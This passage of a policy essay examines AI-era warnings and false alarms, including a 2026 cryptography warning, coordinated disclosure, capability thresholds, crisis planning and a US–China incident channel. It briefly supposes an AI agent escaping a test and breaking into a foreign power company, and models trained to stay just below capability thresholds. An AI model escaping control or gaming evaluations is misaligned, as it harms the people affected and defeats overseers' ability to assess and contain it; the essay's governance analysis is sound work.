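Sabin worries that fewer people will believe the next warning, even if it is as serious as it sounds. In the action rule, this lowers s, because a response prevents less loss if fewer people take part. Testing hospital backups was worth $62 million after an alarm and cost $20 million. If two thirds of hospitals stopped taking part but the ministry still had to pay for the whole program, the program would barely break even.

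It is hard to tell how many of these warnings were false. "Months" has no end date, and neither the June nor the August warning specified an event that would prove it right or wrong. A successful response can also make a correct warning look false. If website owners had repaired PHP quickly after an accurate warning, the week would have been just as quiet as after a false one. An agency that wants people to trust its alarms should therefore state what it expects, by when and how likely it is, and publish its record afterwards.

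### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, three US agencies announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, messages and passwords private. In a joint statement three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

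The companies gave this warning in stages, telling the government first and consulting it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the dates of their discoveries. They planned to tell the public only that a problem existed and that the remedy was to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Its newer standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Eight technology companies endorsed the advice the same day, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

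Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published two other attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had helped find. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both attacks in detail because neither affected any system in use.

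The December plan went wrong within hours. In a joint statement published by the NSA, the agencies said they had found no "immediate and widespread threat". But according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA also urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. The two messages were compatible, because secrets that must last for decades need protection long before a bank password does, but a hurried reader could easily miss the difference.

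That night Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curve cryptography were affected. These are the two main methods behind today's web encryption, and Bitcoin relies on the second. Bitcoin fell by as much as 14 percent, from about $59,300 to $50,900, and the cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours (Torpey, *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*, 2026). Bitcoin later regained part of the loss and was down just over 8 percent (The Korea Times, *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment*, 2026).

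The $200 billion is a poor measure of what the warning cost. Cryptocurrencies had been falling for three months, and investors were also worried about interest rates. Buyers gained some of what the sellers lost, because they paid less. If the weaknesses do affect Bitcoin, a lower price may even be accurate. The confusion still did harm, because many people reacted to a much stronger warning than the agencies had given. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to switch quickly.

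Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was clearer. On December 3, its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He told the public not to worry about their bank accounts, since he expected only states to be able to exploit it. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) adds that Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Both decisions can be right, because AI companies have unusually valuable secrets, which makes L high, and many engineers, which makes C relatively low.

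Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the agencies' silence about which algorithms were affected left the public to rely on scraps of information. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, did not comment until late on December 3, and still named no algorithms. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who knew more had agreed to keep quiet. Soghoian also fears a rushed switch, which would cost more than a planned one and could disable important systems.

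The case for secrecy is that a hint about where to look could help an attacker find the same flaw. Defenders also needed few details, because the remedy was the same whichever algorithm was weak. This is unusual, and with PHP, nobody could repair a flaw without knowing what it was. But part of the secret leaked anyway. The software engineer Filippo Valsorda studied which algorithms the NSA had told operators to remove, and inferred that the problem might be an attack on common elliptic curves. The agencies probably protected the method, which matters most, but gained little from refusing to discuss which systems were safe. They could have prepared a statement on safe systems before December 2, along with plain advice for banks, businesses and the public.

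### Who would act on a warning?

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a standing system for such cases two years earlier. Finders, such as companies and outside testers, would report dangerous capabilities to a coordinator in the government, who would sort the reports and pass the important ones on to defenders. The defenders, such as the agencies responsible for power grids or public health, would then prepare before the news became public. The proposal follows the practice of security researchers, who tell a software company about a flaw before they publish it.

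A shorter version by Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated that an office of 15 people in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would cost $8 million a year. It would handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year, at $8,000 to $80,000 each, and most would come from five to ten companies. The office would begin as a "fire alarm" for large jumps in capability and move to continuous monitoring only if the danger grew. Other agencies would lead a working group for each kind of threat, and a threat to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the president.

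O'Brien and colleagues also described how false alarms could overwhelm the office. The experts they interviewed thought definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies afraid of penalties might then report everything. Others might not report at all because they doubted the law would protect them.

The plan depended on Congress and on reporting duties in President Biden's executive order on AI. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that a new administration might overturn those duties, and President Trump did so in 2025. By mid-2026, the bureau still had no mandate to collect compulsory incident reports.

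The cryptography warning followed a similar path, but without the office. Anthropic and OpenAI were the finders, the NSA and its partners coordinated, and network operators were the defenders. The information reached the government, but this relied on two companies choosing to report it and on agencies with long experience in codes. A company that discovered its model could help design a virus would have a less obvious place to report it, and there would be no counterpart to the codebreaking agencies to assess the claim.

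### Tying a threshold to a measure

Companies and governments can also decide in advance how to respond. An if-then commitment ties a dangerous capability to a specific measure, as OpenAI's limits on Astra do. But testers must be able to tell when a model has crossed the capability threshold. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. A company facing competition may also be tempted to reinterpret its own commitment.

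Governments can plan their responses in a similar way. In late 2026, two AI models solved the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. On December 1, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. This was a sensible response to an uncertain signal because it did not require proof that criminals could use the models, and organizations would benefit from following the advice even if attacks never increased.

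An agency could write down a whole ladder of responses like this one:

| Evidence | Response | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| One test score jumps | Repeat the test and ask the developer for its data | A few days of staff time |
| A second, different test agrees | Warn defenders privately and give them early access | Some unnecessary repairs |
| Testers show that the capability works against realistic defences | Restrict the dangerous functions and issue public advice | Lost sales and some lost trust |
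| Attackers are using it, or an agent is out of control | Suspend the model and isolate affected systems | Large losses for users and the developer |

Each step should have an end date, so that officials have to justify keeping a restriction rather than lifting it.

### Planning for many crises instead of one

The action rule needs a probability, and experts disagree enormously about how likely AI crises are. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, from August 2026, recommends preparing measures that would help in many different crises instead of ranking crises by likelihood. Britain's experience with flu shows the danger of relying on a ranking. A flu pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a virus, as happened with COVID-19. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out new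 risks more than two years ahead, which excludes much of what people fear from AI.

The researchers considered cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. For each threat, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives eight kinds of scenario. They then asked which government capabilities would apply in each scenario, whether officials could use them in time, and how much good and harm they would do.

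Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every method of setting priorities, but they seldom end a crisis by themselves. Mobilizing institutions was decisive in only 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing models already in use. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response depended on 12 of the 13 capabilities the researchers rated, so a government missing any one of them could fail.

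These results are early because the researchers did the ratings themselves, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and rated each at most twice. The results don't show how much a government should spend, since that still depends on how likely the crises are. The method is most helpful with cheap preparations. If an emergency contact list would be worth its cost at a risk of one in 10,000, someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 20 percent can both support it.

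### A channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported that month. Such a channel could make false alarms less dangerous. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. American officials could call early to explain the accident and help the company stop the agent.

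The two governments could learn from a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. Including unexplained incidents allows a government to call before anyone knows the cause. A channel also works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

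The channel suits accidents better than secret discoveries. The NSA shared the cryptography findings with Britain through classified channels, but telling China might have given a rival the first chance to exploit them. Either side might also use warnings to harm the other. China might regard an American alarm about a Chinese open-weight model as an attempt to protect American companies, particularly if the evidence came from one of them. Joint tests on a model that anyone can download would be more convincing than a classified finding.

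### Should thresholds trigger action automatically?

An automatic trigger takes effect without a meeting, so it leaves less room for a company to delay a decision that would hurt its sales, or for an official to put off evacuating a town out of embarrassment. It also makes favouritism easier to spot. With an agreed threshold, for instance, outsiders could more easily have judged the US government's motives for restricting Claude Fable 5.

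But an automatic trigger repeats any mistake in its design. France's vaccine order shows the risk of letting a measure of how far a virus has spread decide how much vaccine to buy. If recession payments had been tied to the Sahm rule, its 2024 alarm would have started them without a recession. Benchmarks are probably less reliable than unemployment figures, and companies can train their models to stay just below a threshold. People can also notice what a rule leaves out. In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles and correctly reported a malfunction.

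Petrov had reason to hesitate because a mistaken response would have been catastrophic and irreversible, whereas Armero's officials could have reversed an evacuation the next morning. Automatic triggers therefore seem best for steps that cause little disruption and are easy to undo, such as repeating a test, notifying defenders or delaying a release by a week. Because indicators can be wrong, a named official should decide on more disruptive steps, and would have, say, 48 hours after the trigger to act or explain in writing why not.
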